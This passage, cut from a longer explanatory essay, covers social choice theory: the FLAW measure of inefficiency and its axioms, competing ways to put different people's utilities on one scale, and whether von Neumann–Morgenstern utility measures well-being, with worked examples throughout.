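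- *Feasibility.* In every problem, some lottery has an inefficiency of 0.

The independence axiom is a weaker form of a condition proposed by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which says that how society ranks two alternatives can depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow pointed out in 1963 that this condition rules out any meaningful comparison of how strongly people prefer things. To find out whether Ann prefers x to y more strongly than Bob prefers y to x, we need to know how each of them compares x and y with something else.

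Gonczarowski and Segev therefore allow the measure to depend on two reference points, which the economist Alvin Roth defined in a 1977 paper on bargaining. The ideal point gives each person the utility of their favourite alternative. The point of minimal expectations gives each person the utility of whatever they like least on the Pareto frontier. In the example, the ideal point is (1, 1) and the point of minimal expectations is (0, 0). No alternative gives Ann and Bob either pair of utilities, but the pairs mark the top and bottom of each person's scale.

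Suppose alternative c becomes unavailable. Both reference points stay the same, because Ann can still get 1 from a and 0 from b, and Bob can still get 0 from a and 1 from b. The axiom then requires the difference in inefficiency between d and a to stay the same, although their individual scores may change. Without c, nothing better than a is available, so the inefficiency of a falls from 0.1 to 0 and that of d falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If a becomes unavailable instead, Ann's favourite is c, so the ideal point moves and the axiom doesn't apply.

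Suppose a second pair, Carol and Dan, face an identical choice on another floor, and neither pair cares what the other gets. Population-size stability requires that if both pairs move from d to c, inefficiency falls by as much as it does when Ann and Bob are the only pair and make the same move. An average loss meets this requirement, but a total loss doesn't, because it would fall by twice as much with two pairs.

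### How the axioms lead to a formula

The first half of the proof follows the same path as the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. Pareto monotonicity makes inefficiency depend only on people's expected utilities, and expected inefficiency then makes it a constant minus a weighted sum of them:

I(L) = k − [w₁EU₁(L) + … + wₙEUₙ(L)].

The minus sign is there because higher utility means lower inefficiency. Pareto monotonicity guarantees that some set of positive weights fits, even when people's utilities overlap and the weights are not unique.

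Feasibility determines the constant k. Some lottery has an inefficiency of 0, and this is the average of its outcomes' inefficiencies. Since none of these can be negative, they must all be 0. At least one alternative therefore has an inefficiency of 0, so k equals the highest weighted sum that any alternative achieves. An alternative's inefficiency is how far its weighted sum falls below that maximum, but the weights could still differ from one problem to the next.

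The second half of the proof rules this out by comparing every problem with a simple reference problem. For two people, the reference problem has three alternatives: a, b, and z, which gives both people 0. Adding z to Ann and Bob's original problem moves neither reference point, because both of them prefer d to z and so z is not on the Pareto frontier. Removing c and d leaves the reference problem, and again the reference points do not move. By the independence axiom, the difference in inefficiency between z and a stays the same throughout.

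That difference is Ann's weight. Going from z to a takes Ann from the bottom of her scale to the top and leaves Bob at the bottom of his. The same argument works for any two-person problem, as long as we set each person's utility to 0 at their lowest point on the frontier and to 1 at their highest, so Ann's weight is the same in all of these problems. Bob's weight is the difference between z and b, and by anonymity it equals Ann's.

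Everyone in a problem now has the same weight, but that weight might still depend arbitrarily on the number of people. For instance, the measure might be the average loss in two-person problems and seven times the average loss in three-person problems. Population-size stability rules this out. Three copies of a two-person problem and two copies of a three-person problem both contain six people, so the multipliers for pairs and for groups of three must both equal the multiplier for groups of six. The same reasoning gives groups of every other size the same multiplier as pairs.

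### The FLAW measure

Gonczarowski and Segev call the resulting measure the Frontier-normalized Loss in Average Welfare, or FLAW. Let Mᵢ be person i's highest utility on the Pareto frontier and mᵢ their lowest. The average normalised utility of a lottery L is

V(L) = (1/n) Σ [EUᵢ(L) − mᵢ] / [Mᵢ − mᵢ],

where the sum runs over all n people. If V* is the highest value of V that any alternative achieves, then

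FLAW(L) = V* − V(L).

The scale chosen for each person's utilities makes no difference. Suppose we replace Ann's utilities with 5u + 3, so that a gives her 8, b gives her 3 and c gives her 6. Her normalised utility for c is still (6 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 0.6. The added 3 cancels when we subtract her lowest frontier utility, and the factor of 5 cancels when we divide by her range.

In the example, the frontier consists of the lotteries between a and c and those between c and b. Ann's and Bob's utilities both run from 0 to 1 over this frontier, so they need no adjustment. The average utility is 0.6 for c, 0.5 for both a and b, and 0.2 for d. FLAW is therefore 0 for c, 0.1 for both a and b, and 0.4 for d.

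The theorem shows that a measure satisfies all six axioms if and only if it is FLAW multiplied by a positive constant that is the same for all problems. We could report FLAW on a scale from 0 to 100, for example, but we would then have to use that scale for every group and choice. Gonczarowski and Segev believe theirs is the first measure for arbitrary sets of alternatives that relies only on vNM preferences and whose numbers, not just their order, follow from axioms.

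They also show that if any one of the axioms were dropped, other measures would satisfy the rest. A measure that gives every lottery an inefficiency of 0 satisfies every axiom except Pareto monotonicity. Giving some people more weight than others violates only anonymity, and adding 1 to FLAW violates only feasibility. Multiplying FLAW by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of people, violates only population-size stability.

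Their example for the independence axiom multiplies FLAW by the product of the distinct prime factors of the number of alternatives. The multiplier is 2 for four alternatives and 3 for three, so if Ann and Bob lost option d, which neither of them wants, the inefficiency of a would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. Within any one problem, this measure ranks lotteries exactly as FLAW does, and so do the measures that add 1 or multiply by 2ⁿ. Axioms that produce only a ranking therefore could not distinguish between these measures.

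The independence axiom also determines which range we use to scale people's utilities. If it fixed each person's worst alternative overall, instead of their lowest point on the frontier, a similar proof would lead to a measure based on relative utilitarianism, the rule Dhillon and Mertens derived for rankings in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). Gonczarowski and Segev accept that their axioms are open to debate and that changing one could produce a very different measure. They don't claim that their axioms are the only possible ones or the best.

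### When people nearly agree

The formula divides by each person's range of utility over the Pareto frontier, so it fails if that range is zero. Gonczarowski and Segev therefore exclude problems in which someone is indifferent along the whole frontier because, they argue, such a person has no real part in the conflict over what to choose. An earlier version of their paper, which used seven axioms, included these problems and assigned infinite inefficiency to any lottery that such a person liked less than the options on the frontier.

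This restriction excludes some ordinary situations. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same favourite office. The frontier then contains only that office and anything else they both like just as much, so both are indifferent along it. If a booking error puts them in a dreadful office, both are clearly worse off, but FLAW can't measure the loss.

FLAW can be very large when people nearly agree. Suppose that alternative a gives Ann and Bob utilities (1, 0.99), b gives them (0.99, 1), and a third alternative gives them (0, 0). Each person's utility varies by only 0.01 on the frontier, so the normalised utility of the third alternative is (0 − 0.99)/0.01 = −99 for both, and its FLAW is 99.5. If the difference between a and b were ten times smaller, the third alternative's FLAW would be about ten times larger, even though that alternative would be no worse for anyone. This is because FLAW measures losses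 relative to the size of people's disagreement, which is very small here. For alternatives on the frontier, FLAW always lies between 0 and 1.

### Scoring a coin toss

A lottery's FLAW is easy to calculate because it is the expected FLAW of its outcomes. A fair coin toss between c and d has a FLAW of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A fair coin toss between a and b has a FLAW of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, the same as choosing outcome a for certain.

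The other five axioms don't imply this, as Gonczarowski and Segev show with a measure based on squared losses. It averages the squares of everyone's shortfalls from their own highest frontier utility, then subtracts the lowest such average that any alternative achieves. Under a, for example, Ann's shortfall is 0 and Bob's is 1, so the average square is 0.5. Under c, both shortfalls are 0.4, so the average square is 0.16, the lowest for any alternative. The score for a is therefore 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34.

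| | Expected utilities | FLAW | Squared-loss measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| b | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| c | (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| d | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Fair coin between c and d | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Fair coin between a and b | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.09 |

On the squared-loss measure, the coin toss between a and b scores 0.09, although both of its possible outcomes score 0.34. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than two moderate ones. Before the toss, Ann and Bob each have an expected shortfall of 0.5, but afterwards one of them has a shortfall of 1. Giving people equal chances therefore lowers the measured inefficiency, but the measure violates expected inefficiency.

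Applying the squared-loss measure to each outcome and then averaging the results would satisfy expected inefficiency but violate the Pareto condition, as averaging the products of utilities does. The coin toss between a and b would score 0.34 and the one between c and d only 0.24, although Ann and Bob both prefer the first.

### What "twice as inefficient" means

A FLAW of 0.1 means that people lose, on average, a tenth of their range of utility over the frontier. Gonczarowski and Segev interpret ratios of FLAW values rather than single values, because the axioms leave the overall unit open and ratios are the same in any unit. They interpret these ratios using what they call "nonmonetary compensating differentials". In economics, a compensating differential is the extra pay that makes up for an unpleasant feature of a job, but here the compensation is a change in probabilities.

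Within one problem, lottery L is twice as inefficient as lottery M if society is indifferent between M and a fair coin toss between L and the best alternative. More generally, if L is r times as inefficient as M, society is indifferent between M and a 1/r chance of L with the best alternative otherwise. In the example, d is four times as inefficient as a, so society is indifferent between a for certain and a lottery with a 25% chance of d and a 75% chance of c. This lottery gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5 each, or 1 in total, which is the same total as a.

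The ratio also determines how much of one risk is worth accepting to reduce another. Suppose a committee's procedure usually selects c but sometimes selects a or d. A reform that lowers the probability of d by one percentage point is worth adopting as long as it raises the probability of a by less than four percentage points, with the probability of c changing to make up the difference.

This interpretation shows how to choose among the four measures at the start of the section. By the square root of the average loss, d is only twice as inefficient as a, yet society is not indifferent between a and a fair coin toss between d and c, because the coin toss has a total utility of 0.8 and a has 1. The square root gives a correct ranking, but its ratios, unlike those of the average loss, do not match any trade-off that society would make between probabilities.

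To compare different problems, suppose that Carol and Dan, on their own floor, choose among alternatives with utilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). Their best average is 0.7, so the first alternative has a FLAW of 0.2. This is twice the FLAW of alternative a for Ann and Bob, even though the two alternatives give the same utilities, because Carol and Dan's best alternative has a higher average.

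A manager responsible for both floors might treat them as one problem with four people, whose FLAW is the average of the two pairs' figures. If Ann and Bob get alternative a while Carol and Dan get their best alternative, the combined FLAW is 0.05. If Ann and Bob get their best alternative while a fair coin decides whether Carol and Dan get their first alternative or their best one, the expected FLAW is also 0.05. The manager should therefore be indifferent between a certain loss for one pair and a 50% chance of a loss twice as large for the other.

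The manager's indifference depends on treating everyone's range over their own frontier as equally important. This may be reasonable for two pairs choosing offices. But if Ann and Bob are choosing an office while Carol and Dan are choosing between medical treatments, each person's range still counts as 1. A FLAW of 0.2 in the second problem is then twice a FLAW of 0.1 in the first only relative to what each pair has at stake, and most people would think the real difference is much larger. Comparisons across problems are more convincing when the problems are of the same kind, as in Gonczarowski and Segev's application to procedures for allocating objects without money.

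### Why average over outcomes?

Gonczarowski and Segev explain why their measure covers lotteries by quoting Arrow's observation that, if a choice between two alternatives is possible, we can't exclude any probability distribution over them as a further option. They then extend the vNM rule for individuals to society, and judge a lottery by the average inefficiency of its outcomes.

Pareto monotonicity does not allow a measure to penalise a lottery just for being risky, even if one thinks society should be more cautious. Suppose the coin toss between c and d scored 0.3 instead of 0.2 because it might turn out badly. Suppose also that another alternative gives Ann and Bob a utility of 0.4 each for certain. Both are indifferent between this alternative and the coin toss, so it must also score 0.3, although it carries no risk. A measure can still be a nonlinear function of expected utilities,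 as the squared-loss measure is.

Harsanyi's premises already require society to rank lotteries by expected utility, which rules out the squared-loss measure. The axiom also requires society to average the inefficiency scores themselves. Harsanyi's premises alone would allow the square root of FLAW, for example, because it ranks all lotteries exactly as FLAW does. The reason to accept the extra requirement is that it gives ratios of scores a meaning in terms of probabilities.

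It also lets us find the FLAW of a random procedure by running it many times, scoring each result and taking the average. Averaging would give the wrong answer with the squared-loss measure, because its score for a lottery depends on each person's chances across all the results together.

The axiom's most disputed consequence, and the one Diamond objects to, is that a gets the same score as a coin toss between a and b. Gonczarowski and Segev reply that their measure is about efficiency and is meant to leave out distribution. They suggest that the same method could produce separate measures of unfairness or inequity to use alongside FLAW.

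FLAW leaves out distribution, but it is still not neutral between Ann and Bob. Alternative a is on the Pareto frontier, and any move away from it would hurt Ann. It has a FLAW of 0.1 because, in a move to c, Ann would lose 0.4 and Bob would gain 0.6, and the measure counts these amounts equally. The coin toss between a and b has the same FLAW, but because c would give both of them a higher expected utility. A FLAW of 0.1 can therefore mean either that everyone could do better or that one person could gain more than another would lose.

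## How should different people's utilities be put on one scale?

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person's utility should get. Setting the weights means fixing the unit of each person's utility, which determines which change for Ann counts as much as a given change for Bob. FLAW does this by giving everyone's utility a range of 1 over the Pareto frontier, but other choices are possible.

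One approach compares people directly, using facts or value judgements that go beyond their preferences. Relative utilitarianism uses preferences alone. It sets the utility of each person's worst alternative to 0 and of their best to 1, so moving anyone from worst to best counts the same. The result depends on whether "worst" and "best" are chosen from every conceivable alternative or only from those available now, called the menu. Frontier scaling uses only the part of the menu on the Pareto frontier.

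### Comparing people directly

In his impossibility theorem, Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can work for every combination of rankings, follow unanimous preferences, avoid having a dictator, and rank any two alternatives only by how people rank those two. A method can meet all four conditions if it can also use comparisons of utility between people, as the economist Hammond points out, but someone still has to supply those comparisons.

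The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth took as his unit the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. Later economists have built formal versions of this idea, according to Karni and Weymark's *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism* (2024). Edgeworth's unit gives more weight to people who notice finer differences, which not everyone will think fair. In 2021, Fleurbaey and Zuber proposed another unit, the value of a small amount of extra consumption to a person at the poverty line, which they treat as the same for everyone.

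The most familiar common unit in economics is money. Consumer surplus, for example, measures a person's gain as the most they would have paid for something minus what they did pay. Peitler and Schlag show that the ranking of outcomes can depend on which good serves as money. Suppose an apple is worth three coins to Ann but only half a coin to Bob, and we can give either one apple to Ann or two coins to Bob. Ann's gain is larger when measured in coins (3 against 2), but Bob's is larger when measured in apples (4 against 1).

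The usual defence of consumer surplus is that when the total rises, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But if nobody pays the compensation, adding up the surplus amounts to a judgement about whose gains matter more.

### Why redundant alternatives lead to equal ranges

Dhillon and Mertens derived relative utilitarianism from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. Their main change lets social preferences depend on how strongly people prefer one thing to another. Instead of Arrow's independence condition, they require only that *redundant* alternatives make no difference. An alternative is redundant if some lottery over the others is equally good for everyone. Ann and Bob both find office D as good as a fair coin toss between A and C, so D is redundant if those two are available.

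Their other axioms include anonymity, continuity and a weak monotonicity condition (broadly, one person's growing support for an option should not count against it). Without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many others share their preferences.

The continuity condition has to be complicated because relative utilitarianism can change abruptly. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives an example with three alternatives. Ann's utilities are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and Bob's are 0, 0.5 − ε/2 and 1, so the totals are 1, 1 + ε/2 and 1. The middle alternative is best for any positive ε, but when ε is 0, society is indifferent between all three.

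Börgers and Choo also give a simpler derivation using similar axioms. They infer people's weights from the choices of a hypothetical planner who satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Suppose the planner would shift one percentage point of probability from Ann's worst alternative to her best, even if this lowered Bob's chance of his best by up to two points. Ann then has twice Bob's weight when each person's utility is scaled from 0 to 1. Three axioms imply that the two weights must instead be equal.

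- *Separability.* The ratio between Ann's and Bob's weights depends only on their own preferences. The planner cannot give Ann extra weight because her tastes are unusual in the group.
- *Invariance.* Changing how someone feels about a redundant alternative, while keeping it redundant, does not change their weight relative to others.
- *Anonymity.* The planner treats everyone alike.

With at least three people, separability implies that each person's weight can depend only on that person's preferences. Suppose everyone except Ann is indifferent between a, b and c, while Ann's utilities for them are 1, 0.6 and 0. Alternative b is redundant because everyone finds it as good as a 60% chance of a and a 40% chance of c. If Ann's utility for b falls to 0.2, b is still redundant, because everyone finds it as good as a 20% chance of a and an 80% chance of c. By invariance, Ann's weight is the same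 in both cases.

Since Ann's weight can depend only on her own preferences, it would also stay the same if the others were not indifferent. A series of such changes, one alternative at a time, can turn any preferences into any others, so her weight cannot depend on what she wants. This rules out a paternalistic planner who gives less weight to people with "bad taste". Anonymity then makes everyone's weight equal.

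The proof leaves out some cases, such as groups in which two people have identical preferences, and it uses more than six times as many alternatives as people. Börgers and Choo also present their axioms as a description of how a planner might choose, not as an argument that planners should choose that way.

### Impartiality between two people

Karni and Weymark reach relative utilitarianism more directly, by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. It requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent. They measure the strength of a preference by the change in a person's chance of getting their best alternative rather than their worst. Ann's preference for office A over office C then has a strength of 1, and so does Bob's preference for C over A. Society must therefore be indifferent between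 the two offices, which is possible only if Ann and Bob have equal weights. Mongin and d'Aspremont had suggested that equal weights could come only from comparing different sets of preferences, but this argument uses only one set.

Karni had taken a similar approach in 1998, but compared how well off people are rather than how strong their preferences are. He gave each person a separate lottery and assumed that people are equally well off if they have the same chance of getting their own best alternative and otherwise get their own worst. If two people's good lotteries match in this sense, and so do their poor ones, society must be indifferent about which person gets the good lottery and which gets the poor one. The resulting rule divides each person's utility by its range.

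Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, considers how to divide a stock of goods. His key axiom is that giving everything to one person, a "dictatorship", is equally bad whoever that person is. Suppose having nothing is worth 0 to both Ann and Bob, while having everything is worth 8 to Ann and 4 to Bob. The two dictatorships are equally bad only if Ann's weight is half of Bob's. In general, each person's weight is 1 divided by the highest utility they could get from the stock.

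All three arguments start from a comparison between people. Karni and Weymark equate people's strengths of preference, Karni equates their levels of well-being, and Segal treats giving everything to one person as equally bad whoever that person is. Someone who thinks that Ann has more at stake than Bob can reject any of these comparisons without making a logical mistake.

### The menu or everything conceivable

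After giving everyone the same range, we still have to decide which alternatives the range covers. Peitler and Schlag explore this with an example about five kindergarten children, which they credit to the economist David Pearce. Under alternative x, four healthy children get 1,001 toys each, and the fifth dies painfully of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each, and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x, but almost anyone who knows the facts would choose y.

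Pearce (2022), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that welfare economics must consider what people experience. Peitler and Schlag rely only on preferences but consider more alternatives. For each healthy child, they imagine an alternative in which that child dies and the others get 1,001 toys. These alternatives aren't actually available, but they show how little one toy matters compared with a life.

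Suppose a healthy child's utility is 1 with 1,001 toys, 0.999 with 1,000 toys and 0 if the child dies. The fifth child's utility is 0 under x and about 1 under y. The total is 4 for x and about 4.996 for y, so y wins. If we scale utilities over the menu of x and y alone, each healthy child's utility is 1 for x and 0 for y, the fifth child's is the reverse, and x wins by 4 to 1. With only two alternatives, menu scaling always gives the same result as a majority vote.

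Peitler and Schlag trace the problem to two of Arrow's assumptions. Under their version of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, society's ranking of the alternatives on a menu cannot depend on preferences about anything outside it. Under *menu independence*, removing alternatives from the menu does not change how society ranks the rest. No rule satisfies both assumptions along with the vNM axioms for society, the strict Pareto principle and anonymity.

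They therefore weaken one assumption at a time by restricting it to *comparable* alternatives. An alternative is comparable to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set, possibly a different one for each person. Office B is comparable to A and C, because Ann finds it as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, and Bob finds it as good as a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. B is not redundant, because no single lottery over A and C is as good as B for both of them.

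| Weakened assumption | Assumption kept | Scale that results |
|---|---|---|
| Menu independence | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0 to 1 over the menu |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Menu independence | 0 to 1 over all possible alternatives |

The proofs require at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people. If there are fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

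Ann and Bob's offices show why the weights are equal in the first theorem. Office A is best for Ann and worst for Bob, and office C is the reverse. Since neither people's names nor the offices' labels may matter, society must be indifferent between A and C, so Ann and Bob have equal weights. If a menu has no such alternatives, we can add them. They are comparable to the existing ones because each person likes them as much as the best or worst alternative already on the menu, so adding and then removing them leaves the original ranking unchanged.

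Peitler and Schlag recommend menu scaling for bargaining, where a fair compromise should not depend on alternatives that someone would never accept. The available options can also affect which choice is reasonable. In Sen's example, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two.

For public policy, Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling over all possible alternatives, because governments often make a series of yes-or-no decisions. Menu scaling would turn each of these into a majority vote, and majority preferences can be cyclic. Suppose three people rank three policies in the orders x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one. This cannot happen if each policy has a fixed score. Peitler and Schlag also warn against inventing a new set of relevant alternatives for each decision, since a planner could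 then justify almost anything.

### Arrow's objection

Relative utilitarianism can change its choice when someone adds an alternative that nobody wants. Suppose a gives Ann and Bob utilities of (1, 0), b gives (0, 1) and c gives (0.6, 0.5). The totals are 1, 1 and 1.1, so c wins. Now add e, which gives (−4, 0). Nobody prefers e to a, because it is worse for Ann and no better for Bob. But Ann's utilities now run from −4 to 1, so we add 4 to each and divide by 5 to put them back on a scale from 0 to 1. Her utility for b becomes 0.8 and for c 0.92, while Bob's utilities stay the same. The totals for a, b and c are now 1, 1.8 and 1.42, so b wins.

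| | Original utilities | Total without e | Total with e, scaled over all four | Total with e, scaled over the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| c | (0.6, 0.5) | 1.1 | 1.42 | 1.1 |
| e | (−4, 0) | – | 0 | −4 |

The winner changes from c to b, which is the worst of the original three for Ann. Adding e widens the range of her utilities, so her differences between a, b and c now count only a fifth as much. Someone who wanted b could therefore make it win by proposing an alternative that is terrible for Ann. Gonczarowski and Segev note that Arrow called relative utilitarianism "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this sensitivity. Frontier scaling avoids the problem, since e is not on the frontier.

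But frontier scaling is still sensitive to new alternatives that somebody does want. Karni and Weymark point out that relative utilitarianism can reverse a ranking when one person gets a new favourite, and so can frontier scaling. If we add f, which gives (3, 0), to the original three, Ann's range triples. Alternative c now has a total of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, while b still has 1. The social ranking changes from c above b to b above c, although neither Ann nor Bob feels differently about them.

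One reply to Arrow is to assume that the set of alternatives already contains each person's best and worst from a "universal" set, as Dhillon and Mertens do in a passage that Gonczarowski and Segev quote. Nobody can then stretch Ann's scale by proposing something worse. But the result then depends on what the universal set contains. If the worst conceivable alternative is worth −4 to Ann and 0 to Bob, b wins. If it is worth −4 to both, the totals for a, b and c are 1.8, 1.8 and 1.82, and c wins again.

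Very bad alternatives also make people's weights depend on their attitudes to remote risks. Suppose Ann and Bob both rank death as the worst alternative and their favourite office as the best. To move from her least favourite office to her favourite, Ann would accept at most a 0.1% risk of death, while Bob would accept up to 1% for the same improvement. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ann's utilities for the offices then differ by at most 0.001 and Bob's by up to 0.01. Bob's preferences about offices therefore count for up to ten times as much as Ann's, perhaps only because he is less afraid of dying.

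Another reply is that an unwanted alternative may still provide relevant information. This fits Arrow's own point that judging strength of preference requires other alternatives. Suppose we add to the kindergarten example an alternative in which all five children die. It is dominated, since x is better for four of them and no worse for the fifth. Relative utilitarianism over the three alternatives includes it in the scale, so one toy counts for little and the rule chooses y. Frontier scaling excludes it and chooses x by 4 to 1.

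Ignoring dominated alternatives therefore protects Ann in Arrow's example but harms the sick child. The cases differ because death is a comparable disaster for all five children, whereas e is a disaster only for Ann. Bob may have equally bad possibilities that nobody listed. An unwanted alternative is a good guide to what is at stake only if we have looked equally hard for everyone's worst case, and judging whether we have requires knowing more than their preferences.

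### Is an equal range fair?

Suppose Ann has severe asthma and wants the office windows open all day, while Bob would be slightly more comfortable with them closed. They could also open the windows for half the day. On scales from 0 to 1, Ann's utilities for open, half-day and closed are 1, 0.5 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 0.6 and 1. The half-day option has the highest total, 1.1. If we judge that Ann's full range matters ten times as much as Bob's, open windows score 10 and the half-day option 5.6. With equal ranges, Ann gives up half of what she has at stake for a small gain in Bob's comfort.

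Menu scaling and frontier scaling both have this effect, because they give Bob a full unit however mild his preference is. If he did not care at all, his utility would be constant and have no influence. Scaling over all conceivable alternatives does better if Bob cares a lot about other things, such as his health or his family. The choice of windows then takes up only a tiny part of his range, much less than Ann's breathing takes up of hers.

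Scaling each person's utility to a range of 1 over the available options gives people an equal say in the present decision, much as a vote does. Scaling it to a range of 1 over everything conceivable gives equal weight to whole lives, and allows for someone having little at stake in a particular decision. Even on this second scale, a person who feels little about anything counts as much as one who feels everything intensely.

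Karni and Weymark accept that this is an ethical choice. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". Even if we could measure well-being objectively, they suggest, we might not want to give people more weight for having a greater capacity for it. An equal range also prevents anyone from gaining influence by claiming unusually strong feelings. But a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being would object that if Ann really suffers more, her extra suffering should count.

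The choice of scale can change a policy recommendation. Peitler and Schlag consider a company that sells the same product to students and adults. It charges students $20 and adults $35, but would charge everyone $30 if the government required a single price. The single price would cut the students' surplus from $10,000 to $2,500 and raise the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so total consumer surplus would rise.

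Peitler and Schlag then scale each group's surplus from 0 to 1, where 1 is what the group would get if the product sold at cost (zero in their example). Moving from separate prices to a single price lowers each student's utility from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises each adult's from 0.25 to about 0.33. Separate prices are therefore better if there are as many students as adults, and a single price is better only if students make up less than about 29% of customers.

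The adults' surplus is larger partly because they are willing to pay more. If they are willing to pay more because they are richer, there is a good case for giving both groups the same range. If it is because they need the product more, using the same range understates the adults' gain. The demand figures are the same in both cases, so choosing between the two measures requires information about the customers' incomes and needs.

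## Does von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measure how well off people are?

Ann's vNM utility for office B stays 70% of the way from C to A whatever range we give her, but this figure comes only from her answers about gambles. If we add her utilities to Bob's to measure how well off they are, we assume that getting B instead of C also gives her 70% of the well-being she would gain from getting A instead of C.

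From the 1970s on, Sen argued that this evidence is not enough, and Weymark later gave the argument a precise form. If they are right, Harsanyi's theorem shows that society should maximise a sum, but not that this sum is total well-being.

### The Sen–Weymark objection

Suppose Ann says that moving from C to B would improve her life exactly as much as moving from B to A. She still prefers B to a fair coin toss between A and C, because she dislikes leaving things to chance. Both views are consistent with the vNM axioms. If C is set at 0 and A at 1, B is at 0.5 on a scale of well-being, but its vNM utility is 0.7 if she is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C.

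The vNM theorem doesn't rule out such a scale. For example, we can cube the expected utility of every lottery. Office B and the lottery 0.7A + 0.3C both go from 0.7 to 0.343, and the fair coin toss between A and C goes from 0.5 to 0.125. Cubing numbers preserves their order, so the new numbers still represent all of Ann's preferences. The exponentials of the old numbers would too. The cubed scale loses only the expected-value form, since the coin toss now has 0.125 instead of 0.5, the average of 1 and 0. Mongin and Pivato stress that the theorem singles out vNM utility as the scale that keeps this form, not as the only scale that fits the preferences.

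They illustrate the danger with a person who prefers a fair coin toss between $1,000 and nothing to a certain $500. In vNM utilities,

½U(1,000) + ½U(0) > U(500), or equivalently U(1,000) − U(500) > U(500) − U(0).

The second inequality is only the first one rearranged, and it can be reversed on another scale that represents the same preferences. So it does not show that the second $500 would satisfy this person more than the first $500, although it seems to.

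The same applies to society's utility. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen's complaint that Harsanyi's theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" of which social welfare is the sum. Weymark makes the related point that the sum is linear only because we chose to write it in vNM utilities. If we instead describe Ann and Bob by the cubes of their utilities, we get the same social ranking by adding the cube roots of those numbers.

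When society adds up utilities, how it trades off Ann's interests against Bob's does not depend on how well Carol is doing, and this remains true after a change of scale. Mongin and Pivato think this would be a major insight into social welfare if we could interpret the utilities as welfare.

The objection can be read as a logical claim or a factual one. The logical claim is correct: vNM utility *need not* measure well-being, because nothing in the axioms connects the two. The factual claim that it *does not* measure well-being needs a separate argument, such as evidence that people dislike risk beyond its effect on their expected well-being. Mongin and Pivato find it unclear whether Sen made the factual claim, and they accuse the fiercest critics of inferring "cannot" from "might not".

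The Sen–Weymark objection would remain even if we knew how to compare Ann's gains with Bob's. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), Greaves separates such comparisons between people from comparisons of one person's gains with each other, which are what the objection is about. Choosing a range for each person settles only the comparisons between people.

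### Dividing 100 pounds

The spacing matters when there is something to divide. Suppose Ann and Bob are to share 100 pounds. Ann's vNM utility for x pounds is √(x/100) and Bob's is x/100, so both scales run from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole sum. Ann is cautious and finds 25 pounds for certain as good as a fair coin toss between 100 pounds and nothing, whereas Bob would need 50 pounds for certain to match the same toss.

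If Ann gets x pounds, the sum of utilities is

√(x/100) + (100 − x)/100.

Each pound moved from Bob to Ann lowers his utility by 0.01. It raises hers by more than that only until she has 25 pounds. The sum of their utilities is therefore highest when Ann gets 25 pounds and Bob gets 75, at 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. An equal split gives about 0.707 + 0.5 = 1.207.

If both had Ann's utility function, the equal split would have the highest total, about 1.414. This is only because each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, so moving money from the richer person to the poorer one raises the total. If both had Bob's utility function, every division would have a total of 1. If both loved gambling and had the utility function (x/100)², giving everything to one person would have the highest total.

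When their attitudes to risk differ, the more cautious person gets less. If Ann's utility were the fourth root of x/100, she would accept 6.25 pounds for sure instead of the coin toss, and maximizing the sum would give her only about 16 pounds. Whether this is a good division depends on why she is cautious. The table shows three situations that fit the original utilities, with each person's well-being on a scale from 0 to 1.

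| What money does for well-being | Total well-being with 25 for Ann and 75 for Bob | Total well-being with 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's well-being rises with the square root of money, Bob's in proportion to it | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| Both rise in proportion to money, and Ann dislikes risk to her well-being | 1 | 1 |
| Both rise with the square root of money, and Bob likes risk to his well-being | 1.37 | 1.41 |

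The first situation is the only one in which maximizing the sum of vNM utilities gives Ann less because Bob can make better use of the money. In the second, she gets a third of what Bob gets, although a pound benefits them equally. In the third, the unequal split lowers total well-being.

### One curve, several explanations

We cannot tell from people's choices among gambles with money which of these situations is real. In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2026) treats vNM utility as the joint result of how much well-being a person gets from an outcome and the person's attitude to risk in well-being, which Dietrich calls "intrinsic risk". The same curve therefore has many explanations, including these for Ann's square-root curve:

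| Ann's well-being from x pounds | Her attitude to risk in well-being | Her well-being from 25 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| √(x/100) | Neutral | 0.5 |
| (x/100)^¾ | Slightly averse | 0.35 |
| x/100 | Averse | 0.25 |
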